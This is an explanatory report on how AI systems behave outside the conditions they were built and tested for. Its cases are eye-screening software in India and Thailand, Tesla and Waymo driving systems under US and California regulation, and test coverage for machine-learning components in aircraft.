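The team later changed the rule so that a specialist first reviewed the rejected images alongside the patient's records, as Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* describes. This reduced unnecessary journeys without making the software accept worse photographs. It also brought back some of the specialist work the system was meant to save.

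A strict check raises accuracy on the photographs it accepts and lowers the number of people who get an answer. A maker can raise either figure by letting the other fall, so a buyer needs both. The accuracy figure also doesn't measure whether patients whose photographs were rejected ever reached the specialist.

### Routine use in India

The best evidence from large-scale use comes from Aravind Eye Hospitals in southern India, where the same Google system has screened more than 600,000 people. For *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (2025), Brant, Singh and colleagues, several of whom worked for Google, randomly sampled images about once a quarter between 2019 and 2023. US ophthalmologists graded 4,537 of these images, one per patient, from 45 sites.

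For severe or proliferative retinopathy, the most dangerous stages, sensitivity was 97.0% and specificity 96.4%. The system graded four of the 146 severe cases as moderate, but moderate disease also leads to a referral, so none would have gone without one. With a sample of that size, the true rate of missed referrals could be as high as about 2%.

Accuracy was comparable to that in earlier trials. For sight-threatening disease, a broader category that includes swelling at the centre of the retina, sensitivity in India was 95.9% and specificity 94.9%. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022), a prospective study of 7,651 Thai patients, reported 91.4% and 95.4%. The Indian figures are probably somewhat too high, because Brant and colleagues counted only gradable photographs on which all three graders agreed.

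The system still rejected more images than the ophthalmologists did, marking 20.9% as ungradable compared with their 13.1%. Its rate was 32.5% among patients over 60 and 14.9% among younger ones. These rates aren't comparable with the 4% in the IDx-DR trial, because that trial counted patients rather than images and allowed up to six attempts. Brant and colleagues say the rejection threshold was set to protect diagnostic accuracy and that each institution could in principle adjust it. At Aravind an ungradable image leads to a referral, so the strict setting protects patients who can travel for it.

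There is no comparable evidence for IDx-DR. Brant and colleagues believe their study was the first large one to measure the accuracy of any approved eye-disease AI after deployment. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026) cites the maker's figure of more than 1,000 clinics using IDx-DR, but this measures adoption rather than accuracy. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (2026), by Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, adds three more pre-planned trials of a rival product, with over 1,200 patients, but no results from routine use.

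### Off-label use and new cameras

In the United States, a doctor may generally use an authorised device outside its indications, or "off-label", on their own medical judgement, but the maker may not promote it for such use. A doctor could therefore screen a 16-year-old with IDx-DR, although the label gives no accuracy figure for that age.

*Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* describes a randomised trial, ACCESS, in which autonomous AI raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed screening to 100%. This supports screening young people this way, but a high completion rate does not show that the results are accurate, and a missed case could falsely reassure a family.

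Changing the camera carries a similar risk. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* (2022) tested a commercial program in house-to-house screening of 11,199 people in India. Its developers had built it on photographs that experts took with fixed hospital cameras through widened pupils, but the field workers used a handheld camera without pupil-widening drops. Sensitivity for disease that needed a referral was 72%, and only about 30% of the program's referrals were correct. Its quality check accepted about 35% of the photographs that graders considered unusable. The camera, operators and patients all changed together, so the study can't isolate the camera's effect. It does show that a quality check, which is itself a model, can fail under shift.

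The maker of IDx-DR ran a new trial of its own handheld version at eight primary care sites in 2023. According to *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*, the new camera takes one image per eye, with less contrast and a smaller view of the retina.

### Agreeing changes in advance

A label that names one camera and one software version soon becomes restrictive. The 2018 authorisation included a protocol specifying how large a change would require a new FDA submission. Version 2.3 went through a new submission, and the review took 269 days, ending in June 2022, according to the 510(k) database. The updated device was still limited to the NW400 camera.

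In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve another route, the predetermined change control plan. In its original submission, the maker describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test each one, and their risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new submission, provided the device remains safe and effective, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. A change outside the plan may still need a review.

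Suppose an eye-screening company wants its software to accept images from an updated camera. The plan could require the company to photograph several hundred patients with both cameras, and could set a minimum sensitivity and a maximum rejection rate. If the new camera met both limits, the company would update the software and the label; otherwise, the scope would stay the same.

The FDA issued the current version of its final guidance on these plans for AI devices in August 2025. Like other FDA guidance, it is not legally binding. The approach suits shifts that a maker can foresee and test. A plan for new cameras wouldn't have helped with the bright rooms in Thailand unless it also covered lighting.

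### Monitoring after sale

The FDA's position on monitoring is less settled. In draft guidance from January 2025, the agency acknowledged that the performance of AI devices may degrade in use and recommended that makers have a plan for detecting this (HealthExec, *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*). The draft was still not final in October 2026, when the agency made finishing it a priority for the next 12 months (Taylor 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

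On 3 December 2026 ECRI, a non-profit that works on patient safety, announced an FDA contract to monitor AI devices in real use. More than 1,600 authorised AI devices are already available. The plan is to analyse 12 months of data from hospitals and publish the results on public dashboards, according to Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*. Recruitment of hospitals runs until March 2027, so results are some way off.

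Small case numbers will slow this monitoring, as they do for sepsis alarms. Aravind's sampling found only about eight severe cases a quarter, so a programme would need to pool many hospitals or sample more of the patients likely to have severe disease. The rejection rate is easier to track because no specialist has to grade anything.

Hospitals also need to decide how to respond to a warning. ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, urged buyers to decide in advance how they will detect failures and who can take a device offline (*ECRI says it will work with the FDA*, Health Data Management, 2026).

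## Driverless cars and the conditions they are permitted to drive in

Developers of driverless cars call the conditions a car is designed to drive in its operational design domain, or ODD. A car may meet conditions outside its ODD while it is moving, often with passengers inside, so developers also have to plan how it will stop.

The term "operational design domain" (ODD) comes from J3016, SAE International's standard on driving automation. The standard defines an ODD as the operating conditions in which a particular driving system is specifically designed to function. These can include limits on place, weather and time of day, and features of the road or traffic that must be present or absent. Because the definition is about design, an ODD describes where the developer intended the system to work and is not evidence that it works there. Aircraft regulators now apply the idea to individual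 components.

J3016 also sorts systems into levels, which determine who has to act when a car reaches the edge of its ODD. At Level 2 the system steers and controls the speed, but the driver must watch the road constantly. At Level 3 the driver may look away but must take over on request. At Level 4, the level of today's robotaxis, the system must reach a safe state without human help. A Level 5 system could drive wherever and whenever a person could.

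A short ODD for an imaginary robotaxi might look like this:

| Condition | Permitted | How the system can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Area | A mapped district of 60 square miles | Position on the map |
| Roads | Paved streets and freeways | Map |
| Speed | Up to 65 mph | Map and speedometer |
| Weather | Dry or light rain, visibility above 150 metres | Forecast and sensors |
| Hours | 5 a.m. to midnight | Clock |

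Software can enforce most of this list before the car sets off. The route planner uses only permitted roads, a limit known as a geofence, and the booking system blocks rides outside the permitted hours or when the forecast is bad. During the trip, the car compares its sensor readings with the limits. If conditions go beyond them, it begins a fallback (the J3016 term), which ends in a minimal risk condition, usually a stop where a crash is unlikely. On a city street the car can pull over, but stopping in a freeway lane may be more dangerous than driving on to the next exit.

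In 2025 ASAM, a standards body for the car industry, published OpenODD, a computer-readable format for describing an operational design domain (ODD). Each condition becomes a named quantity with a permitted range, such as rainfall in millimetres per hour. A program can then check whether a test scene, or a moment in a recorded drive, falls inside the ODD. This makes gaps in testing easier to find, but only for conditions that someone has named.

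### Autopilot's limits were in the manual

A carmaker can also put limits in writing and leave it to the driver to follow them. Tesla did this with Autopilot, a Level 2 system. Its Autosteer function keeps the car in its lane. Tesla told drivers in the owner's manual to use Autosteer on limited-access highways, which have no cross traffic, but the software let them switch it on elsewhere.

In May 2016 a driver using Autopilot died near Williston, Florida, when his Tesla hit a lorry that was turning across the highway. In March 2019 another died in much the same way at Delray Beach, also on a road with crossing traffic. After the Williston crash, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents but can't make rules, asked Tesla and other carmakers to restrict systems like Autopilot to the conditions they were built for. Its report on Delray Beach named Tesla's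 failure to do so as a contributing factor. Tesla maintained that operational design domain (ODD) limits do not apply to a Level 2 system, because the driver decides where to use it.

That argument depends on drivers always watching the road, since an attentive driver can brake for a lorry on any kind of road. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, found that many were not watching. It reviewed 956 crashes and in April 2024 published findings on the 467 that it considered relevant. In 211 of them, the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid. In another 145, it left the road where grip was low, for example on a wet surface. NHTSA identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver appeared to play a part. It concluded that Autopilot's checks on the driver's attention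 were too weak for a system that permitted so much.

In December 2023, while that investigation was still open, Tesla recalled about two million cars to update their software. The update added warnings and extra checks for drivers who used Autosteer away from limited-access highways, but it still let them do so. In April 2024, NHTSA opened another inquiry into whether the recall was adequate, partly because cars with the new software had also crashed. A hard limit was technically possible, since General Motors restricts Super Cruise, a rival Level 2 system, to roads it has mapped.

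Tesla stopped including Autosteer on new US cars in January 2026, though cars already on the road kept it. Its more advanced system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), is also meant for city streets, so the stated scope now includes crossing traffic. In October 2024 NHTSA began investigating that system after four crashes in poor visibility caused by conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. The agency wanted to know, among other things, whether the software can detect when visibility is too poor for it to work properly.

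### California makes the ODD part of the permit

California requires manufacturers of driverless cars to enforce limits on the conditions the cars drive in. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules in April 2026, set out in its *Order to Adopt*. A manufacturer that wants a deployment permit must identify its operational design domain (ODD) and certify that the cars are designed to be incapable of driving themselves outside it. It must also list restricted conditions such as bad weather, explain how the car recognises them, and describe what the car does if it ends up outside the ODD anyway. Acceptable responses include handing over to a remote driver, moving away from active lanes, and continuing to a place where the car can stop safely.

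The manufacturer must also have driven at least 50,000 autonomous miles on public roads "throughout the intended operational design domain". California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) explains that the requirement applies to each phase of testing, first with a safety driver and then without one. For heavy trucks, the minimum is 500,000 miles.

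Fifty thousand miles is enough to expose common problems but too little to measure rare ones. If a car completes that distance without a particular kind of failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure happens less than about once in 17,000 miles. A fleet driving a million miles a week could still have up to 60 such failures in that time. The rule also sets no minimum mileage for each condition within the ODD. If a company drives half of its test miles on freeways, and one freeway mile in 1,000 has a closed lane, its cars will drive about 25 miles past closed lanes during the test. The manufacturer must also submit a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe, and the DMV may ask outside experts to review it.

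A permit holder needs a new approval before it can make any of these changes:

- drive on a new type of road or in a new area
- raise the maximum speed by more than 15 mph
- change the days or hours of operation
- remove a restricted condition named in the permit
- add a different make or model of vehicle, or change the level of automation.

For an ordinary car, each application requires an updated safety case and at least 25,000 test miles throughout the intended operational design domain (ODD). A company can add a weather restriction immediately because that change doesn't require an application.

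The DMV can also narrow the ODD by area, type of road or weather, and it can do so immediately if it finds an imminent hazard. It lifts the restriction once the manufacturer convinces it that the problem is solved. Local emergency officials can declare a temporary no-go zone, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area.

### A flooded road in San Antonio

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs robotaxis in 15 US cities, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Its 2026 federal recalls document in unusual detail how the company changed its system's written scope after failures. In a software recall of this kind, the company reports a defect to NHTSA and corrects it, usually by sending new software to the cars.

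NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) gives Waymo's account of an incident in San Antonio, Texas, on 20 April. An empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit, detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The car had detected the hazard, so the fault was in how it responded.

The same day, Waymo "modified the approved scope of operation" for all 3,791 vehicles that could drive without a person inside. It used weather controls and map changes to keep the cars away from faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was higher.

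Waymo narrowed the deployment distribution without changing the model. A company can do that within hours, whereas correcting and testing driving software may take weeks. The new limits had to depend on things Waymo could know in advance, such as the weather and the location of the road, because the depth of the water is unknown until a car gets there. They are therefore likely to rule out many trips on passable roads, and they would not cover a flood from a burst water main. In a letter dated 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA noted that the final remedy was still under development and told Waymo to file an amended report.

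### Closed lanes on open freeways

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025. Police1 reported at the time that passengers in the San Francisco area could ride 45 miles down U.S. 101 to San Jose's airport. Freeways were therefore within the cars' permitted scope, but from April 2026 the cars repeatedly drove into freeway sections that road crews had closed.

| Date in 2026 | Entries | Waymo's response |
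|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April, Phoenix | 6 | Restricted freeway driving, then improved its awareness of closures |
| 18 May, San Francisco Bay Area | 7 | Restricted freeway driving again, installed new software from 16 June, resumed on 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Made an update on 6 November to reduce exposure to closed lanes |
| 9 November | 3 | Paused freeway driving in every city |

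The April and May cases come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the filing for a recall of 3,871 vehicles in June. In Phoenix, the cars failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into planned work zones. In the Bay Area, seven cars drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo said the software had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the work zone, or both. Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* reported no collisions or injuries from the 13 entries into work zones.

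The June software was meant to recognise work zones better, give them more weight relative to other hazards, and slow the car if it might already be inside one. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and made its remote staff better able to help a car that had entered one. By 29 June every vehicle capable of driverless operation had the new software.

An earlier fix did not keep Waymo's cars out of closed lanes. Waymo's November filing lists eight more incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo made an update on 6 November, and three cars entered coned-off lanes a few days later, according to the same filing, quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). This sequence suggests that the update was inadequate too. *California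 bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) dates a similar entry by three cars, on U.S. 101, to 5 November, the day before the update. If that is the same incident, the company's filing is probably the better guide to the date.

Without the number of freeway miles driven in each period, nobody outside Waymo can tell whether the June software made entries rarer. The drop from 13 entries in the spring to 11 in the autumn could reflect a large improvement if the cars drove many more freeway miles in the autumn, or no improvement if they didn't.

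On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from driverless operation on California's freeways. It called the repeated entries an "imminent hazard to public safety", which is the test in its new rules. It also cited a car that tried to pass highway patrol vehicles slowing traffic on Interstate 280. The order covers Waymo's permits for both driverless testing and deployment (*DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*, 2026), so the company can't collect driverless test miles on those roads in the meantime. To return, Waymo has to show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026).

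Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets too, although the order applied only to California. On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerns the closed lanes. Rivers reports that Waymo had no final remedy for this problem at the end of the month, so for now it is keeping the cars off freeways. The other concerns cars that didn't stay stopped for police directing traffic by hand, a problem Waymo had corrected before it filed.

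Fifteen of the 24 entries happened on three days. All the cars run much the same software, so if one mishandles a closure, the next to arrive is likely to do the same. Human drivers also miss signs, but not all the same sign for the same reason. An early report from the first car can protect the rest of the fleet if the company notices it and updates its maps within minutes.

### Why 82% fewer injury crashes doesn't settle the matter

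Waymo's overall safety record is much better than these incidents might suggest. The company analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, Fortune reported in November. Rivers notes that Waymo's figure for serious crashes is 95% fewer.

The two sets of facts are compatible because a rare condition barely changes an average over all miles. If the human rate of injury crashes is set at 1, Waymo's is 0.18. If one mile in 10,000 passed a closed lane, and the cars crashed on those miles at 100 times the human average, this would add 0.0001 × 100 = 0.01 to Waymo's rate, and the reduction would fall from 82% to 81%. None of the 24 actual entries caused a collision, so they add nothing to the count of injury crashes. Most of the 270 million miles were probably on ordinary streets, since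 the freeway service was only about seven months old in June and Waymo had suspended it for part of that time.

The 82% figure is still relevant to whether the ban was wise. If passengers who can't take a Waymo on the freeway ride with a human driver who is more likely to crash, the ban could cause more injuries than it prevents. The DMV would need Waymo's crash rate on freeways, including in work zones, to judge this, and that rate can't be worked out from the 82% figure. Passengers may also benefit from the lower average risk while road crews face most of the danger when a car fails to recognise a closure.

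### A rare condition inside the written scope

Tesla's software let drivers leave its stated scope, whereas Waymo's cars stayed within theirs, at least by road type. The list of permitted conditions included "freeways" without distinguishing ordinary freeway driving, which the cars handled well enough for passenger service, from driving on a freeway with a lane closed, a rare condition that they sometimes handled badly.

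Adding "except closed lanes" to the ODD would not have been enough. The car would have to recognise a closure to obey the exception, and failing to recognise closures was part of the defect. Limits on hours or areas don't have this problem, because they can be checked with a clock or a map, without relying on the driving software.

Better maps can help with closures that crews announce in advance, as they had in Phoenix. California's rules require manufacturers to certify that they have a process for updating maps when the road physically changes. But a crew may start early or move its cones, and a crash can close a lane without notice. A company could also use a proxy, as Waymo did for floods, by avoiding freeways at the hours when most roadworks take place. If a company keeps freeways in its ODD, its cars will still meet some closures, so it has to treat closures as part of the scope and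 test for them specifically.

It's uncertain how much distribution shift contributed to the failures. If the training data contained few closures, the cars may have failed to recognise them for the same reason that the weather models failed on strong cyclones, but the recall filings don't give the composition of the training data. Waymo's explanation for the Bay Area entries also suggests a different kind of fault, in which the car detects the cones but drives between them to avoid another hazard. Training on more pictures of cones might not correct a bad choice between two hazards.

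### Holding out the rare scenes

As with the tumour slides, a random split of driving data would do little to reveal such a weakness. Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, published in August, describe a way to build harder tests from existing recordings. It has two parts:

1. A characterisation function describes each scene by one property, such as a score for how dangerous it is.
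2. A splitting function removes the extreme end of that property from training and keeps it for the test.

They applied it to about 45,000 scenes from a public Waymo dataset. The task was trajectory prediction, in which a model is given the recent movements of road users and predicts where they will go next. This is one component of a driving system, which uses predictions such as where the cyclist ahead will be to decide what to do. The team trained four modern models and a simple one that was given only the past path of a single vehicle, with no information about the road or other road users.

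Each model made six predictions per scene. The final-position error is the distance between the true end point and the closest of the six predicted end points. The collision rate is the share of scenes in which a predicted path comes within 25 centimetres of another road user's actual path. The table shows how much each measure, averaged over all five models, changed between the familiar scenes and the test scenes.

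| Scenes kept for the test | Final-position error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| A random 15% | +0.6% | −0.2% |
| The 15% with the most irrelevant road users, after removing those users | +21.1% | −21.9% |
| The 15% with the highest danger scores | +10.9% | +25.6% |
| Those with unusual road layouts | +13.0% | −5.4% |

The models showed no apparent loss of performance on the random split. Of the three deliberate splits, the one with dangerous scenes produced the smallest increase in position error but by far the largest increase in predicted collisions, so a developer who measured only position error would have thought it the mildest shift.

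Some of these increases may reflect harder scenes, and the simple model offers a rough check. In the test with irrelevant road users, the team removed parked cars and other users that shouldn't affect the vehicle's path. The simple model never saw other road users, so removing them couldn't affect it, yet its error still rose by 12%. The busy scenes must therefore differ in other ways, and only part of the 21% increase can be due to the removal. On the unusual layouts, which were mostly long, straight roads, the simple model's error fell by 5% while the errors of the other four rose by between 8% and 37%, so unfamiliarity explains those four increases better than difficulty does.

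Relative increases can also mislead someone choosing a model. AutoBot, the smallest of the four modern models, had the largest relative increase in collisions on the dangerous scenes, 45%, but its rate rose only from 2.2% to 3.2%. Wayformer, the most accurate at predicting position, went from 5.2% to 6.6%. Even the simple model had a lower rate than Wayformer on those scenes, at 5.3%.

Navarro and colleagues attribute all the differences to the shift, but they trained each model only once per split, so the choice of random seed may account for some of them, as it did with the tumour detectors. The large gap between the random split and the others is probably real, but the ranking of the four models is less certain.

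None of the three splits concerns roadworks, and trajectory datasets generally don't record the weather or the time of day, so the method can't yet cover a whole ODD. A developer could add a split for closed lanes by labelling every scene that contains cones or a closure sign and keeping all of them out of training. This would show how well the prediction component handles closures when its training data contained none. But the developer would still have to test the complete driving system, in simulation or on a private track with real cones, to find out whether the car stays out of the closed lane when it also has another hazard to avoid.

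## Aircraft systems: turning a list of operating conditions into tests

The ODD of a driverless car covers the whole vehicle. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft in the EU, also wants a separate ODD for each machine-learning component on board, such as a camera system that finds the runway during an approach.

Engineers already write down the conditions in which an aircraft has to work, but EASA's March 2024 concept paper explains that this description is too coarse for choosing training data. "Daytime approaches in light rain" may be enough for a pilot, but the people collecting images need to know how bright and how blurred the images should be. The component's operational design domain (ODD) therefore lists measurable quantities and their permitted ranges.

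The operational design domain (ODD) also has to record which values occur together. On a standard approach, an aircraft descends at three degrees, so it is about 950 feet above the runway when it is three nautical miles away. Heights up to 3,000 feet and distances down to half a mile may both belong in the ODD, yet no normal landing passes through 3,000 feet at half a mile. If the ODD listed only a separate range for each value, it would include that combination, and a developer might collect images for it while having too few of ordinary approaches.

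### Six kinds of data in a flight envelope

In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023), Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues describe an ODD in terms of the data a component will receive. They group its parameters into the environment (such as temperature or image brightness), the operation of the aircraft (such as altitude and speed) and the health of the system (such as whether it must keep working after a sensor fails). Each parameter has a range and, where relevant, a distribution.

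One example starts from a flight envelope, the set of altitudes and speeds at which an aircraft must be able to fly. One component handles only take-off, so its operational design domain (ODD) runs from a standstill to Mach 0.4 and from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. There are too few recorded take-offs from below sea level to train on, so the ODD of the model inside the component starts at sea level. The component has to detect when a runway is below sea level and handle that take-off without the model.

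| Category | Meaning | Example for the take-off model |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Correct data inside the ODD | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 ft |
| Edge case | One parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at sea level |
| Corner case | Two or more parameters at their limits | Mach 0.4 at sea level |
| Outlier | Outside the ODD | Mach 0.5 at 5,000 ft |
| Inlier | Bad data that an error has moved inside the ODD | 20,000 ft recorded as 2,000 ft |
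| Novelty | Inside the ODD as written, but different in a way the list omits | A take-off in warmer air than the training data contained |

Whether a condition is nominal, an edge case or an outlier depends on which operational design domain (ODD) is used. Mach 0.1 at sea level is an edge case for the model's ODD but nominal for the component's, which extends below sea level. Some outliers turn out to be mistakes in the list of operating conditions. For example, heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, so the developer must either exclude them in writing or extend the range to Mach 0.5 and collect data for the added speeds.

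A simple range check catches outliers, and comparing two independent sensors may catch inliers. Novelty is the hardest category to handle. The same airspeed gives a lower Mach number in warm air, so a model that receives only altitude and Mach number can mistake a hot-day take-off for a slower one. Relative to the listed inputs, this is concept shift. Kaakai and colleagues point out that in-flight monitoring may not detect it. Engineers who knew to monitor temperature would already have put it on the list. Checking whether the model's output is within a plausible range can sometimes catch the resulting error, but the main defence is a thorough search for missing parameters during design.

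### From the list to the flight

In conventional avionics, engineers trace each piece of code to a written requirement. Nobody writes the rule that a network learns, so EASA asks for *learning assurance* instead. The developer has to show that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the component performs as required on new data and under disturbances. For a runway camera, the work might go like this:

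1. The developer describes who will use the system and for what, and lists the aircraft's operating conditions.
2. It translates these into an ODD for the camera, with ranges for brightness, contrast, blur and position relative to the runway.
3. It turns the ODD into data requirements, for example 300 test images of rainy approaches at dusk, from at least 20 airports.
4. It collects the images, removes faulty ones and keeps whole airports back for testing, so that no runway appears in both the training and test sets.
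5. It trains the model, freezes it and tests it, first on a computer and then on the aircraft's own hardware.
6. In flight, a monitor compares the measurable conditions with the ODD and withdraws the camera's output when they leave it. Recorded flights reveal conditions that the list missed, and the developer revises the ODD.

The test data must cover the whole ODD with what EASA calls "the necessary level of completeness and representativeness". A dataset is complete if it has examples from every part of the ODD, and representative if their proportions match real operations. A random sample of images from a year's flights would be representative but might include no fog at dusk. Using an equal number of images for every condition would make the dataset complete but include far too much fog, which a developer can correct for by reweighting the results, as with the day and night images.

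Werner (2026) notes in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* that EASA doesn't prescribe tools or processes for checking whether a dataset is representative and complete. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report*, from a research project on approving machine learning, offers a grid for choosing among methods. To check representativeness, a developer can compare the distributions of each quantity and of pairs of quantities in the dataset with those in recorded flights. To check completeness, the usual approach is to divide the operational design domain (ODD) into cells and count the examples in each.

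### Two million data points and 97% of the cells empty

In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) turned cell counting into a procedure and applied it to VerticalCAS, a collision-avoidance system under development that advises pilots to climb or descend. Its ODD has five quantities. They divided the height difference between the two aircraft into 100 bins, each aircraft's vertical speed into 32, and the time until their closest approach into 60. The fifth quantity, the system's previous advice, has nine possible values. This gives 100 × 32 × 32 × 60 × 9 = 55,296,000 cells.

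The team assumed that the other aircraft flies level and ignored the previous advice, which left 192,000 cells. They then used physics to remove cells that can't lead to a collision. The pilot's own aircraft climbs or descends at no more than 3,200 feet a minute, or about 53 feet a second, and a near-collision means passing within 100 feet. So ten seconds before the closest approach, only height differences up to 100 + 10 × 53 = 630 feet matter. They also removed cells in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically, which left 76,416.

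The team's existing simulations contained 1.97 million data points, but these fell into only 2,001 of the 76,416 cells, or 2.62%. Nobody had designed those simulations for coverage, so the low figure isn't surprising. The procedure also lists the empty cells, which engineers can turn into new simulations.

Stefani and colleagues say the last reduction, from 192,000 cells to 76,416, discards nothing relevant to safety, but that depends on the system behaving sensibly in the discarded cells. If a pilot is descending safely away from another aircraft, a faulty model could issue an instruction to climb back towards it, and the tests would not include that case. The earlier reduction matters more because it leaves out encounters in which the other aircraft climbs or descends towards the pilot's own. The written scope would have to exclude those encounters even if every remaining cell were filled.

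A cell also counts as covered after one test, whether or not the system answered correctly. A developer needs many more tests in each cell to estimate how often the system fails there.

### 540,000 images for a runway camera

Suppose the ODD of a runway camera has five altitude bands, six distances, four times of day, five types of weather and three runway surfaces. That makes 5 × 6 × 4 × 5 × 3 = 1,800 combinations.

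The rule of three gives the number of tests needed for each combination. If a component fails at rate p, the chance that it passes n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, so after n tests without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. With 300 tests, this limit is 1%. Testing all 1,800 combinations this way takes 1,800 × 300 = 540,000 images.

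Even that number is too low. The images must be independent, so 300 nearly identical video frames from one approach would not be enough. The 95% confidence also applies to each combination separately. If every combination had a true failure rate of 1%, nearly 90 of the 1,800 would still pass by luck. To be 95% confident about all of them at once, a tester needs about 1,050 images for each, or 1.9 million in total. Even a good component, with a true failure rate of one in 1,000, would fail at least once in about a quarter of the combinations, and each of those would need more images to establish the same 1% limit.

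Knowing how aircraft fly can reduce the number of tests needed. If only two altitude bands are normal at each distance, 12 of the 30 pairs of altitude and distance remain, which leaves 720 combinations and 216,000 images. The aircraft can check its altitude and distance in flight, so the system can enforce this narrower ODD.

Pairwise coverage cuts the number much further by requiring only that every value of each condition appear in at least one combination with every value of every other condition. Six distances and five altitudes make 30 pairs, so the full ODD needs at least 30 combinations, and 30 are enough. At 300 images each, that is 9,000 images instead of 540,000.

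Pairwise testing leaves many groups of three conditions untested. Time of day, weather and surface can combine in 4 × 5 × 3 = 60 ways, and 30 tests can include at most half of them. The camera might work with every pair of dusk, rain and asphalt, yet fail when all three occur together and a low sun reflects off the wet surface. Covering every group of three takes at least 150 combinations (six distances × five altitudes × five types of weather), or 45,000 images. The method comes from conventional software, where most faults depend on one or two settings. A network combines thousands of pixels at once, so there is less reason to expect its failures to depend on only one or two conditions. The 1% limit also applies only to the 30 combinations tested.

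A failure rate of 1% is also very high for aviation. For large aircraft, a failure that could destroy the aircraft must occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this through tests alone would take three billion failure-free hours. Developers therefore need other protection, such as an independent system that checks the component's output. In its 2024 paper, EASA said it would at first accept supervised-learning components only below the two highest assurance levels, which cover software whose failure could have catastrophic or hazardous effects.

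### Whether the list describes what the network responds to

This counting assumes that the list names the conditions that affect the network. Ryan and McDermid (2024) argue that it often won't in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, a position paper from the SAFECOMP computer safety conference. People write the list in terms such as rain, fog and road layout, while a network receives arrays of numbers. The network may easily handle fog that is hard for a person, yet struggle with something no person would notice. They show a picture of street art that an image-recognition program labelled as a bus. Listing and testing more types of weather wouldn't have predicted that error, and might have given engineers false confidence.

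Their second example, the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, supports the argument less well. An automated test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, after its software had repeatedly changed its classification of her. US investigators found that the software was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a marked crossing. People had left this case out of a list they wrote, and they could have added it in human terms. Medical examples support the argument better, because networks recognised the hospital or the scanner from details that no doctor would have thought to list.

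Ryan and McDermid propose examining the trained network to find the domain in which it actually works, then adding protection where that domain has gaps. They would retrain the network only for a serious gap that engineers can't manage another way. They don't know how feasible this is, because engineers would have to translate the network's internal features into something they can analyse, and possibly repeat this after each retraining.

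Defenders of written domains can accept much of this. Stefani and colleagues say that tests covering the listed conditions don't necessarily cover the network's internal features evenly, and that developers need both kinds of coverage. Unlike a map of those features, the written list is something a pilot can read and ordinary instruments can check.

Another response is to derive the ODD from data. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, place a bell-shaped bump around each recorded operating condition. The i-th bump has a height αᵢ(x) of 1 at the recorded condition and falls towards 0 further away. For a new condition x, the bumps combine into a single score:

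α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

If two recorded conditions are close enough to contribute 0.6 and 0.5, and the others contribute nothing, the score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. A condition is inside the ODD if its score reaches a threshold. If engineers know that some conditions must stay outside the ODD, the method shrinks the nearby bumps until those conditions score below the threshold.

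The threshold comes from a "false-exclusion budget", the share of valid conditions the developer is willing to exclude by mistake. With a budget of 5% and 99 valid conditions set aside, the usual rule is to set the threshold at the fifth-lowest score among them. Another valid condition from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it falls below the threshold at most 5% of the time. The budget doesn't limit how often invalid conditions are accepted.

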